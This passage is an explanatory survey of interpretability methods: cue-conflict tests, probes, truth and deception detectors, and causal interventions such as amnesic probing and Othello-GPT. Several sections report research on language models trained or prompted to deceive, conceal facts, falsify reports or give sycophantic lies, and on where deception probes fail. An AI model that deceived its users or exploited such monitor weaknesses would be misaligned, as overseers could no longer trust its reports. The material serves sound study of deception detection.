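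The two papers' conclusions conflict less than their titles do. Geirhos and colleagues counted a picture filled with many bottles as a "bottle texture", so a network that recognized small pieces of outline could score as texture-biased in their test and as reliant on local shape in the other paper's test. When cues conflict, a network can also classify a picture by one cue because it is prominent in that picture, even if the network depends more on another cue in ordinary photographs.

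The score also leaves out how often a network names either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same score as one that names them in 80% and 20%. When CNNs could answer with any label they knew, their answers to the original pictures matched the shape only 4% of the time and the texture 21%. Kim and colleagues built a new test from purified shapes and textures, and on it ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which amounts to no preference. The new test takes its shapes and textures from different kinds of object, such as clocks and strawberries, so it is better evidence of what a network can recognize than of which cue it would follow when the two conflict.

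### Newer models that take pictures and text

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, fall between the older networks and people in how often they go by shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the 2018 pictures (*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, 2024). The models went by shape in 53–74% of the decisions that matched a cue.

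Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested newer models on seven other conflicts and collected ten human answers for every picture. In one conflict, a photograph of an object had another object's name written across it. People named the pictured object 67.5% of the time. In the Qwen3.5 family of models, the figure rose from 29.4% for the smallest model to 96.5% for the largest. Another conflict combined the coarse, blurry structure of one picture with the fine detail of another. People went by the coarse structure 79.5% of the time, and no model did so more than 61.0% of the time. No conflict had every model leaning the opposite way from people, so these results don't support a general claim that models see differently from people.

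Results from a single picture can mislead. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" on top. When asked to name the animal they saw, six of seven models answered "Dog" in all fifty trials. The Qwen3.5 results show that these consistent answers to one sparse drawing would poorly predict a large model's answers to photographs.

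Counting top answers has a similar weakness, because a model that leans 51 to 49 towards the written word on every picture would count as 100% biased. Gavrikov and colleagues therefore also recorded the models' answer probabilities, and found that the models usually put most of the probability on one cue.

### Odd-one-out judgments

Odd-one-out tests, unlike conflict cases, don't require an investigator to name the rival concepts in advance. The person or model sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, and the investigator works out afterwards which distinctions would explain the choices. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes the human version, which uses photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Which two objects seem most alike can depend on the third. Tomato and milk pair when the third object is a table, because both are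 food, but if the third is wine, milk may pair with wine because both are drinks.

A common way to analyze odd-one-out choices gives each object a list of scores and uses the dot product of two lists as the similarity between the objects. The probability that a pair belongs together is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to that similarity. Suppose the scores stand for "food" and "drink", with tomato at (2, 0), milk at (1, 2), wine at (0, 2) and table at (0, 0). Tomato and milk have a similarity of 2, and the table has a similarity of 0 with both, so the table is the odd one out with probability e² / (e² + 1 + 1), or 79%. If wine replaces the table, the tomato becomes the odd one out with probability 87%, because milk and wine have a similarity of 4. The choice changes even though each object's scores stay the same. In practice, a computer finds the scores that best predict people's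 choices, and people then name what each position in the lists represents.

The human collection has grown to 4.7 million judgments from 12,340 people, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024) gathered the same number from models and summarized them with 66 scores per object. These scores were stable, predicted further choices, and grouped objects much as people do, though not identically. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible triplets, so 4.7 million judgments cover less than half a percent of them. Conclusions about the untested triplets assume that the scores carry over to them.

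Using exactly three objects may also affect the result. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) used sets in which one object had a unique shape and another had a unique color. The model's preferences were fairly consistent with four or more objects, but with three it favored shape more strongly, and the difference between the picture and text versions reversed. The researchers found no explanation. Odd-one-out choices show which similarities a model uses in a particular setting, but they are weak evidence of where it would draw the boundary of a category such as "insult".

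### How the question changes the verdict

A model's answer also depends on the wording of the question. One prompt in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026) includes an instruction to focus on each object and ignore the background. That instruction makes sense for comparing objects, but it would spoil a test of whether the model recognizes wolves by the snow behind them.

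In the 2026 experiments by Gavrikov and colleagues, Google's Gemma-4-12B based its answer on the written word for 6.6% of pictures when asked "Which option best describes the image?" and for 98.7% when the prompt directed it to the text. The neutral question had measured a default that the model could easily depart from. Other defaults barely changed under any prompt the researchers found. Showing the models five solved examples instead of an instruction rarely got them to follow the pattern, even when they could state it. They identified the rule "go by the text" in 74–100% of their explanations but followed it in only 3–35% of cases.

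Supplying a definition changes verdicts for people as well. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) had 354 people and four language models rate 300 news articles for bias on a six-point scale. The definition they were given for "linguistic bias" concerned either loaded words, grammar that obscures who did what, or demeaning labels, and people's average ratings were 3.77, 3.40 and 2.97 respectively. The largest gap between definitions was about 0.8 points for people and between 1.1 and 1.5 for the models. Models were usually more sensitive to the definition than people were, but for gender bias the gap was 0.34 points for people and only 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B. Making a definition longer without changing its content had little effect.

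A model that rates an article differently when the definition changes is doing what the user asked. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped definitions between labels, for example by giving "neutral" the definition of "contradiction", and found signs that models ignored the definitions. When GPT-4 judged whether one sentence follows from another, its agreement with the original labels fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It would have fallen to around zero if GPT-4 had followed the swapped definitions. On hate speech, agreement fell further, from 0.42 to 0.27.

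A model's verdict on a case reflects both the model and the prompt. To test how a model applies a definition, apart from what it associates with the word being defined, an investigator can replace the word with a meaningless label such as "category K".

### Cases that ordinary use has not settled

Researchers can also use invented names to test how far a model will extend a concept it has just learned. Tür and colleagues showed five models an object, gave it a made-up name, and then altered it in up to twenty steps. The models and 30 people rated whether the name could still apply, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Both were most sensitive to changes in shape and parts. But after ten steps of deforming an object or removing parts, people's average ratings had fallen below 3, while most models' ratings remained between 4 and 6.

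Some of this gap may come from the models' tendency to agree. One of them, Qwen2-VL, still gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases when it was shown two entirely different objects. Any test of unusual cases should include a control like this, since otherwise a tendency to agree can be mistaken for a broad concept.

Some cases may have no right answer to compare with. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith discusses how people extend a concept beyond the cases they learned it from, weighing intuitions about particular cases against general principles and possibly revising either. He imagines an AI with a slightly inhuman concept of honesty, "schmonesty", which could match honesty in all the cases that matter in practice and differ elsewhere. He observes that when two philosophers disagree about an unusual case, it isn't always clear whether they started with different concepts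 or extended the same one differently.

The same uncertainty affects the insult filter. Suppose a program strings words together at random and posts "You are an idiot". Readers who agreed on all 1,000 of the site's comments might disagree about whether this is an insult, since nobody meant it. If the filter flags it, the owner learns something about how the filter's rule extends to new cases, but can't conclude that the filter's concept differed from the readers' all along.

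### Is the pattern of verdicts all there is?

One view is that a concept is just a stable pattern of verdicts. We attribute concepts to other people from what they say and do, without examining their brains. Gavrikov and colleagues (2026) defend a related method, arguing that controlled changes of input can characterize a system without access to its internals. They present this as a complement to studying the internals, which is a weaker claim than saying the internals don't matter.

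Kripke raised a difficulty for the stronger view. People make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting to carry when they add. If a person's concept of addition is whatever pattern their answers form, these answers are correct under a different rule rather than mistaken. A defender can reply that only answers given under good conditions count. Kripke responded that nobody can specify the good conditions without first deciding which rule the person means to follow.

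Another objection is that two systems can agree for different reasons. Equal accuracy is weak evidence of a shared method, because the systems may fail on different cases. Error consistency measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. Two classifiers that are each right on 80% of pictures will both be right or both be wrong on 68% by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they coincide on 84%, their consistency is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. In a 2024 study by Gavrikov and colleagues, vision-language models scored between 0.51 and 0.79 against the image-processing networks inside them, so the language part was changing some of the decisions.

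Even perfect consistency would not answer the objection. Suppose, in another invented example, that one filter checks every word against a list of swear words, while a second estimates how offensive readers would find each word. They agree on every comment on the site. A defender of the verdicts view can reply that the filters would disagree about a newly coined swear word, so they never agreed on every *possible* case. But we can stipulate that the second filter's estimates happen to match the list for every possible text. We could then not tell the two apart by their verdicts on any comment, yet they could still respond differently to retraining. Ten examples of a new swear word might add one entry to the first filter's list but change the second filter's verdicts on many related words.

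The verdicts view is right if "the model's concept" means how the model currently sorts cases. But anyone who plans to retrain or edit the model also needs to know how it reaches its verdicts, and the two filters show that any set of cases, however large, may fail to reveal this.

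## Training a probe for a concept that can be named

The comment filter in the invented example flagged only two of ten polite insults. Its verdicts don't show whether it failed to detect the belittling in the other eight or detected it but still didn't flag them. A probe can help determine which happened because it uses the filter's activations rather than its verdicts. To train one, an investigator needs a name for the concept and examples with and without it.

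### From examples to activations

Ideally, the examples differ only in the concept. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, took short passages from old books as templates and had a language model write two new passages based on each, one with the concept and one without. For the concept of ambition, one template was a line in which Miss Anstice wants some girls to understand something. In the version with ambition, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers. In the version without it, Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. Because both versions copy the template, sentence structure should not reveal which one contains the concept.

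The researchers then used a separate prompt to label every passage, refining it until its labels agreed with human labels more than 90% of the time. They kept only pairs whose two halves received opposite labels, which left 11,854 passages for ambition. They used 70% of these for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for the final test.

The investigator runs each passage through the model and records activations at some layer. Each token's activation can draw only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole passage. The usual alternative to using the last token is to average the activations of all the tokens. Researchers don't know beforehand which layer will represent a concept most clearly, so they train a probe at many layers and compare the probes on the passages set aside for choosing settings. Choosing the layer by final test score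 would inflate that score, because one layer out of many will do well by luck.

### Two formulas for a probe

A difference-of-means probe subtracts the average activation of the examples without the concept, μ₀, from the average of those with it, μ₁:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The result is a direction, w, which gives a new activation *h* the score w · h. The probe classifies the concept as present if the score exceeds a threshold, often the midpoint between the scores of the two averages. Suppose that insults average (2, 1, 0) and other comments average (0, 1, 1). Then w is the difference, (2, 0, −1), the averages score 4 and −1, and the midpoint is 1.5. A comment with the activation (1.5, 3, 0.5) scores 2.5, so the probe classifies it as an insult.

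A logistic probe turns the weighted sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

A computer adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average of −log(probability given to the correct label) over the training examples. If it arrived at the weights above and b = −1.5, the same comment would get a probability of 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%.

The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two groups, helpful or not. Logistic fitting finds what best separates the labels, which may be a minor feature that happens to predict them in the training data. Neither method is better in general. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) states that difference-of-means probes for truth generalize to some new factual subjects, whereas Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared several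 designs and chose a logistic one.

Accuracy depends on the threshold, so many papers report AUROC instead. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and a value near 0 means the probe ranks the examples backwards.

### Random labels and random concepts

A powerful enough classifier can learn almost any labeling by rote, and its success then reveals little about the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. Suppose a probe identifies parts of speech. The control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "walk" might count as an adjective wherever it occurs, and the investigator trains and tests a second probe on these labels. The difference is called selectivity:

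selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones on parts of speech, at similar accuracy.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored about 94% on parts of speech and 74% on the control, a selectivity of only 20 points. The paper disputes the assumption that accuracy on the control's random labels comes entirely from the probe's own learning. Activations carry information about which word the model is processing, and a probe that extracts this information well will also do well on the control.

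Abdelwahab and colleagues instead shuffled the training labels, tested on the true ones, and saw accuracy drop to about 50%. This drop is weak evidence, because a probe trained on shuffled labels should score 50% on true ones whether or not it memorized anything. In a better check, they compressed the activations until the probe had 40 weights instead of 4,096, too few to memorize some 8,000 training passages. Ambition probes on Llama-3-8B still reached 75–84% accuracy, compared with 81–92% at full size.

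Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning lead to success when copied into another run. Activations from early positions succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the researchers shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

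Been Kim and colleagues introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) for image classifiers in 2018. To test for a concept such as stripes, the investigator collects pictures of stripes and fits a linear classifier that separates the network's activations for them from its activations for random pictures. The classifier's direction is taken to represent the concept. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which moving the activations a small step in this direction raises the network's "zebra" output. However, two sets of random pictures also produce a direction with a score, even though it represents no meaningful concept. The investigator therefore repeats the procedure many times with random pictures in place of the stripes, and accepts the result only if the scores for stripes differ significantly from the scores for random pictures.

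A probe can pass all of these controls and still detect a real concept other than the intended one. For example, a supposed insult probe that responds only to swearing would be highly selective and would easily beat random sets of comments. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, therefore claims too much when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property.

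### What the words alone give away

A classifier that uses only the text shows how much of a probe's accuracy is available without the model. Abdelwahab and colleagues unintentionally ran a similar test. At layer 0, before the model has combined any words, each token's activation depends on that token alone, so the average over all tokens amounts to a summary of the vocabulary. That average identified ambition with 87% accuracy, while the last token's activation was useless, as expected. A last-token probe in the final layer reached 92%, so on short passages a classifier based only on which words appear would have been competitive with it.

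In 32-sentence stories where only two sentences expressed the concept, the running average no longer tracked it, but the last-token reading rose above the threshold in those two sentences and fell afterwards. This suggests that the model's processing contributes something, although a running average over a whole story is a weak baseline. A word-count classifier restarted at each sentence would have been a fairer comparison.

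### When two concepts coincide

In 900 of the 1,000 invented comments, insult and swearing are either both present or both absent, so a probe that detects only swearing is 90% accurate as an insult probe. The site's owner can discover this by measuring accuracy separately on each of the four groups: insults with swearing, insults without it, other comments with swearing, and other comments without it. Training on equal numbers from each group removes the advantage of relying on swearing, because swearing alone then predicts the label only half the time.

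Suppose the owner retrains the probe this way and it separates new polite insults from new compliments with 88% accuracy (again an invented figure). The activations then carry information about belittling, whether or not the filter uses that information to produce its answer.

A probe can't learn to distinguish two concepts if they have the same label in every training example, however many examples there are. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, demonstrates this with a game in which a model reads a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the answer the game calls for are therefore the same with allies and opposite with rivals. When an ally-trained probe is tested on rival conversations, its AUROC for the true bit and its AUROC for the expected answer must add up to exactly 1. In a Gemma model trained with rewards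 to deceive rivals every time, such a probe scored 0.006 for the true bit, and so 0.994 for the expected answer. The low score alone was no evidence that the information had gone, since a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may only be detecting a copy of the prompt.

Retraining a probe for each condition can mislead researchers in a similar way. Jayabahu varied the instructions to a Llama model and tested two probes on each variant, one retrained for that variant and one carried over unchanged. In the most extreme case, both were perfect on allies, but the retrained probe scored 0.080 on rivals while the unchanged one scored 0.986. A comparison based on retrained probes would therefore have attributed a change in the probe to the model.

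Probes are usually tested on a new subject to check that they detect the intended concept, but the new data must also separate that concept from the pattern the probe might have learned instead. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for lies about geography also worked perfectly on lies about science and history. However, *Rift* notes that all the lies shared a template, which the probe may have detected instead of deception.

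### How many alarms are right

A probe that passes these checks can still be nearly useless for finding something rare. Suppose it detects 95% of the passages that contain a concept, raises a false alarm on 1% of the others, and the concept occurs in one passage out of 1,000. In 100,000 passages there are 100 real cases, of which the probe catches 95. It also flags 1% of the remaining 99,900, or 999 passages. The share of alarms that are right is

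95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1% for half the alarms to be right. If a second check had the same error rates as the first probe, 90% of the passages flagged by both would be flagged correctly, but only if their errors were independent. Two probes trained on the same examples tend to make the same mistakes.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss many cases when its threshold is set to give few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested AI agents under pressure, and its probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification, and this fell to 18.9% when the false alarm rate was 1%. Even a 1% rate per turn would cause a false alarm in 18% of harmless 20-turn runs if errors were independent. The activations also came from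 a different model that processed transcripts of the agent's runs, so the results show what that model could detect, not the agent's internal state.

A probe's measured performance also depends on how its threshold is set. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) rebuilt a deception probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported as catching at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. The released code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the method called for an average score per answer. With this corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

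### Searching for truth without labels

Truth is the concept over which researchers have argued most. A truth probe would be most valuable for statements that people cannot check, and those are the statements nobody can label. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), works as follows:

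1. Turn each yes-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Record both activations. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" and the average "No" activation from each "No", so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Fit a logistic probe that gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, and minimize the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
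4. Answer "yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The first term in step 3 penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes uncertainty. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. The formula does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, which means the reported accuracy cannot fall below 50%.

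Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS did not fall (82.1% without them, 83.8% with them). This was the most promising result because it suggested that CCS could recover what a model had stored even when its output was false.

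Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the formula does not favor truth over any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z. Setting p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions that have the property, and the reverse for those that don't, makes both penalties exactly zero.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team also ran experiments to test whether training finds them. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones, and in many training runs it predicted the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead contained a random opinion from a character called Alice, CCS predicted Alice's opinion. A probe trained with labels worked well throughout, so the information about the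 reviews was still in the activations. CCS also largely agreed with a standard method that picks the direction of greatest variation and ignores consistency, so its results seem to come mostly from the paired texts rather than the consistency formula.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested CCS on plain facts and their negations. The probes almost satisfied the formula but were right only 50–57% of the time. At two of the three layers, they had learned to detect negation, and their scores averaged at least 0.97 for affirmative sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones. The subtraction in step 2 should have prevented this. The paper also argues that a probe for "true and commonly believed" would satisfy the formula as well as a probe for "true", because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability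 that it is false or lacks P, equals 1.

### Replies to the critics

One technical reply, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), accepts that the most prominent feature left after step 2 may not be knowledge, and proposes normalizing clusters of activations separately to remove distractions like the added words. That may work for those words, but an investigator who does not know what the distractions are cannot be sure that only truth remains.

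A more ambitious reply is to require more consistency, such as obedience to the other laws of probability. Levinstein and Herrmann answer that these laws would rule out some properties but would not come close to isolating truth. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model can also represent someone else's beliefs, which pass the same tests if that person is coherent. Burns had suggested that a model contains only a few truth-like features, so people could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect a great many, because predicting internet text requires tracking the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. Their experiments do not establish this because, as they acknowledge, the probe that seemed to track Alice's opinion may have detected only whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", occurred twice.

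The critics are right that consistency alone cannot identify truth. A probe trained on labeled statements might still find a truth direction, but it may not generalize to negated statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on labeled affirmative statements, accuracy was 81–83% on scientific facts and 37–41% on negated ones. Adding the affirmative scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%.

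### Truth and deception probes in new settings

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) trained a truth probe for each of several tasks and found that the probes mostly failed on the other tasks, except among sets of factual questions. It concludes that models have no universal truth direction. Part of its evidence is that most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5, but this is a loose standard for "orthogonal" because it includes any angle above 60 degrees. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary angles are poor predictors of how well a probe transfers to another task, because they include thousands of dimensions in which activations hardly vary. When they weighted dimensions by how much activations vary along them, similarity between directions explained 98% of the differences in transfer, up from 56%.

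Ying and colleagues' probes transferred well between five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where a model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, and Ying and colleagues conclude from this that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones.

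Joint training is weaker evidence for a shared feature than it appears. Suppose that truth in factual statements shows up only in the first entry of an activation, and truth in replies to flattered users only in the second. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) each read only one kind, but a probe with weights (1, 1) reads both, even though the two kinds share no feature. The paper's comparison of training stages is more informative about where the gap comes from. In the Llama 70B model, probes trained on other kinds of truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before the model was trained as a chat assistant, and 0.62 afterwards.

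von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined what earlier probes had learned instead of truth. They had models answer questions as ordinary assistants and as characters who reject known facts, such as a flat-earther. Many probes separated the true answers from the false ones, but the instructions alone would have sufficed for that. The researchers then placed both answers after the same instructions to play the character. Another test set truth against obedience: asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model's answer was either "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong brackets, or "[11]". These are AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

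| What the probe's training contrasted | Different instructions | Same instructions | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, some negated | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| As the first row, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

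Except in the bottom row, the values in the last column are so far below 0.5 that the probes must track obedience or something close to it. The bottom row shows the probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed. Its perfect score against obedience is unsurprising, because its training included examples in which obedience meant giving a false answer. The 0.976 is better evidence, because the training contained no characters like those in that test. Other confounders probably remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the obedience test and two similar ones, but only 0.171 when the instructions were the same.

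The disagreement is partly about what the probe should detect. Von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that tracked the flat-earther's beliefs would fail by this standard, but it would be the right tool for finding out what the character believes.

All these models lied because a prompt led them to. Cooney and colleagues instead trained 13 test models to conceal something, and kept only cases in which the model's written reasoning revealed the lie. One model used feminine French endings for a user it took to be a woman, then denied knowing the user's gender. The rebuilt Goldowsky-Dill probe's median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 with prompted lies to 0.52 with these models. A "Did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. Their AUROCs fell less,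 to 0.75 for both, so some of the loss came from thresholds that didn't suit the new models. A language model that read the transcripts, including the reasoning, reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the cases were selected so that the reasoning revealed the lie.

Even a perfect truth probe would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) reports that some models reliably mislead people with statements that are not false. Detecting these statements requires collecting and labeling examples of deception itself.

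## Testing whether the network uses what the probe found

In the invented example, a probe separated polite insults from compliments with 88% accuracy, but the filter flagged only two of ten polite insults. The filter's later layers may not use the information the probe reads. A researcher trains a probe separately from the network, so its accuracy doesn't measure what later layers do with the same activation.

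Suppose the next step in a network multiplies an activation's three entries by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results. A property stored only in the first entry then cannot affect the output, however well a probe reads it. Real networks have plenty of room for such unused information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. In one part of each layer, 3,072 numbers feed into 768 weighted sums, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the sums.

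### Removing, adding and swapping a direction

Researchers test whether a network uses a direction by changing the activation along it while the model runs. The formulas are simplest if the direction v has length 1, meaning the squares of its weights add up to 1. The direction (0.6, 0, −0.8) from the first section has length 1. It gave a reading of 2.0 for the activation (2, 1, −1) and −0.2 for (1, 3, 1).

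**Removal**, or ablation, subtracts the activation's whole extent along the direction:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

Here (2, 1, −1) becomes (0.8, 1, 0.6), which has a reading of 0. Readings along perpendicular directions stay the same. If the network needs the property, its performance should get worse on tasks that depend on the property but not on other tasks.

**Steering** adds a multiple of the direction:

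h′ = h + αv

With α = 3, the reading rises from 2.0 to 5.0. The output should shift towards whatever the concept implies, and away from it when α is negative.

**Patching** takes the reading from a run on input A and puts it into a run on input B:

h′ = h_B + (v · h_A − v · h_B)v

Patching from the first activation into the second gives (2.32, 3, −0.76), whose reading is 2.0. This test has the most specific predicted result. If the direction carries a landmark's location, patching from "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in" should make the model answer "Paris".

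Researchers should write down their prediction before running the test, because almost any change in output can look meaningful afterwards. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) set out three possible outcomes in advance for features in GPT-2 Small that respond to particular names: removing them could ruin the model's answers, weaken its preference for the right name, or do nothing. Removing one feature weakened the preference, but the model still chose the right name on 98% of prompts after Munigety removed fifteen at once. A network can use a feature without depending on it, so a removal that leaves the answers intact doesn't prove the feature is unused.

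Each test also needs controls, because any edit may produce an activation unlike those the network normally computes, and this alone can damage the output. Researchers therefore repeat the test with random directions, removing the same number of directions or adding a vector of the same length. They also measure performance on tasks that the concept should not affect, and try several strengths, since a small edit may do nothing and a large one may break the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tried four strengths and chose the smallest that had a measurable effect without pushing too many results to an extreme.

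Their study also tested formulas that estimate each feature's influence without an intervention. The formulas' estimates agreed moderately to strongly with one another (rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but they correlated at most 0.28 with the size of the measured steering effects. Agreement between such estimates is therefore a poor substitute for running the intervention.

### Erasing properties from BERT

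Removing the directions one linear probe uses may leave the same property readable along others. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the removal, training a new probe each time on what was left, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to the final activations of BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

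| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Words right, no edit | Words right, random directions removed | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 59.3% | 57.7% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Named entity (person, place and so on) | 90.7% | 86.1% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 84.4% | 31.8% | 57.0% | 54.6% | 33.3% |
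| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 71.2% | 11.4% | 57.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The probe for phrase starts beat guessing by 26 points, yet removing that information lowered BERT's score by less than one point. The probe for named entities beat guessing by less than 5 points, but removing that information lowered the score by more than 9. So how well a probe detects a property is a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

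The last row shows why the random control matters. The procedure removed so many directions for grammatical relations that removing the same number of random directions did the same damage. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses these relations, based on a version of the test in which the input included the word BERT had to predict. This evidence is weak because even in that version, random removal cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while targeted removal cut it to 7%.

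The result for phrase starts also leaves open whether BERT uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may have used them already, and their method removes only what a linear probe can find.

### Othello-GPT

The most thoroughly studied case is a network that learned the board game Othello. Players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must trap at least one opposing disc between two of the player's own, which changes the trapped disc's color. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of the squares played, not the board or the rules. On new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. The rate was 0.02% when the training games left out one of the four opening moves,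 so the model could not have been relying on memorized games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27–29% error on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which had an extra layer, reduced the error to 1.7%, while their error on the untrained network was about 26%. The researchers concluded that the model represents the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

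To test whether the model used this board, they edited it:

1. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
2. Adjust the activation at the latest move in small steps until the nonlinear probe reports the new board.
3. Let the next layer run and repeat the adjustment there, up to the last layer. Otherwise later layers would draw on information that the edit had not reached.
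4. If the new board has *N* legal moves, take the model's top *N* predictions and count the illegal moves among them and the legal ones missing.

The rules of Othello determine exactly how the predictions should change. The unedited model averaged 2.68 errors when measured against the new board, and the edited model averaged 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model's predictions depend on a representation of the board.

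It left open which representation the network uses. As the first section described, linear probes do far better when they classify discs as "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the color of the player about to move, than when they classify them as black and white. Let *m* be 1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let *t* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black whenever *m* × *t* = 1. A linear probe can add *m* and *t* but cannot multiply them, so it cannot recover the color. The linear black-and-white probes were right 75% of the time. A probe that recognized every empty square and guessed the color of every disc would be right about 74% of the time, because about 53% of squares hold a disc.

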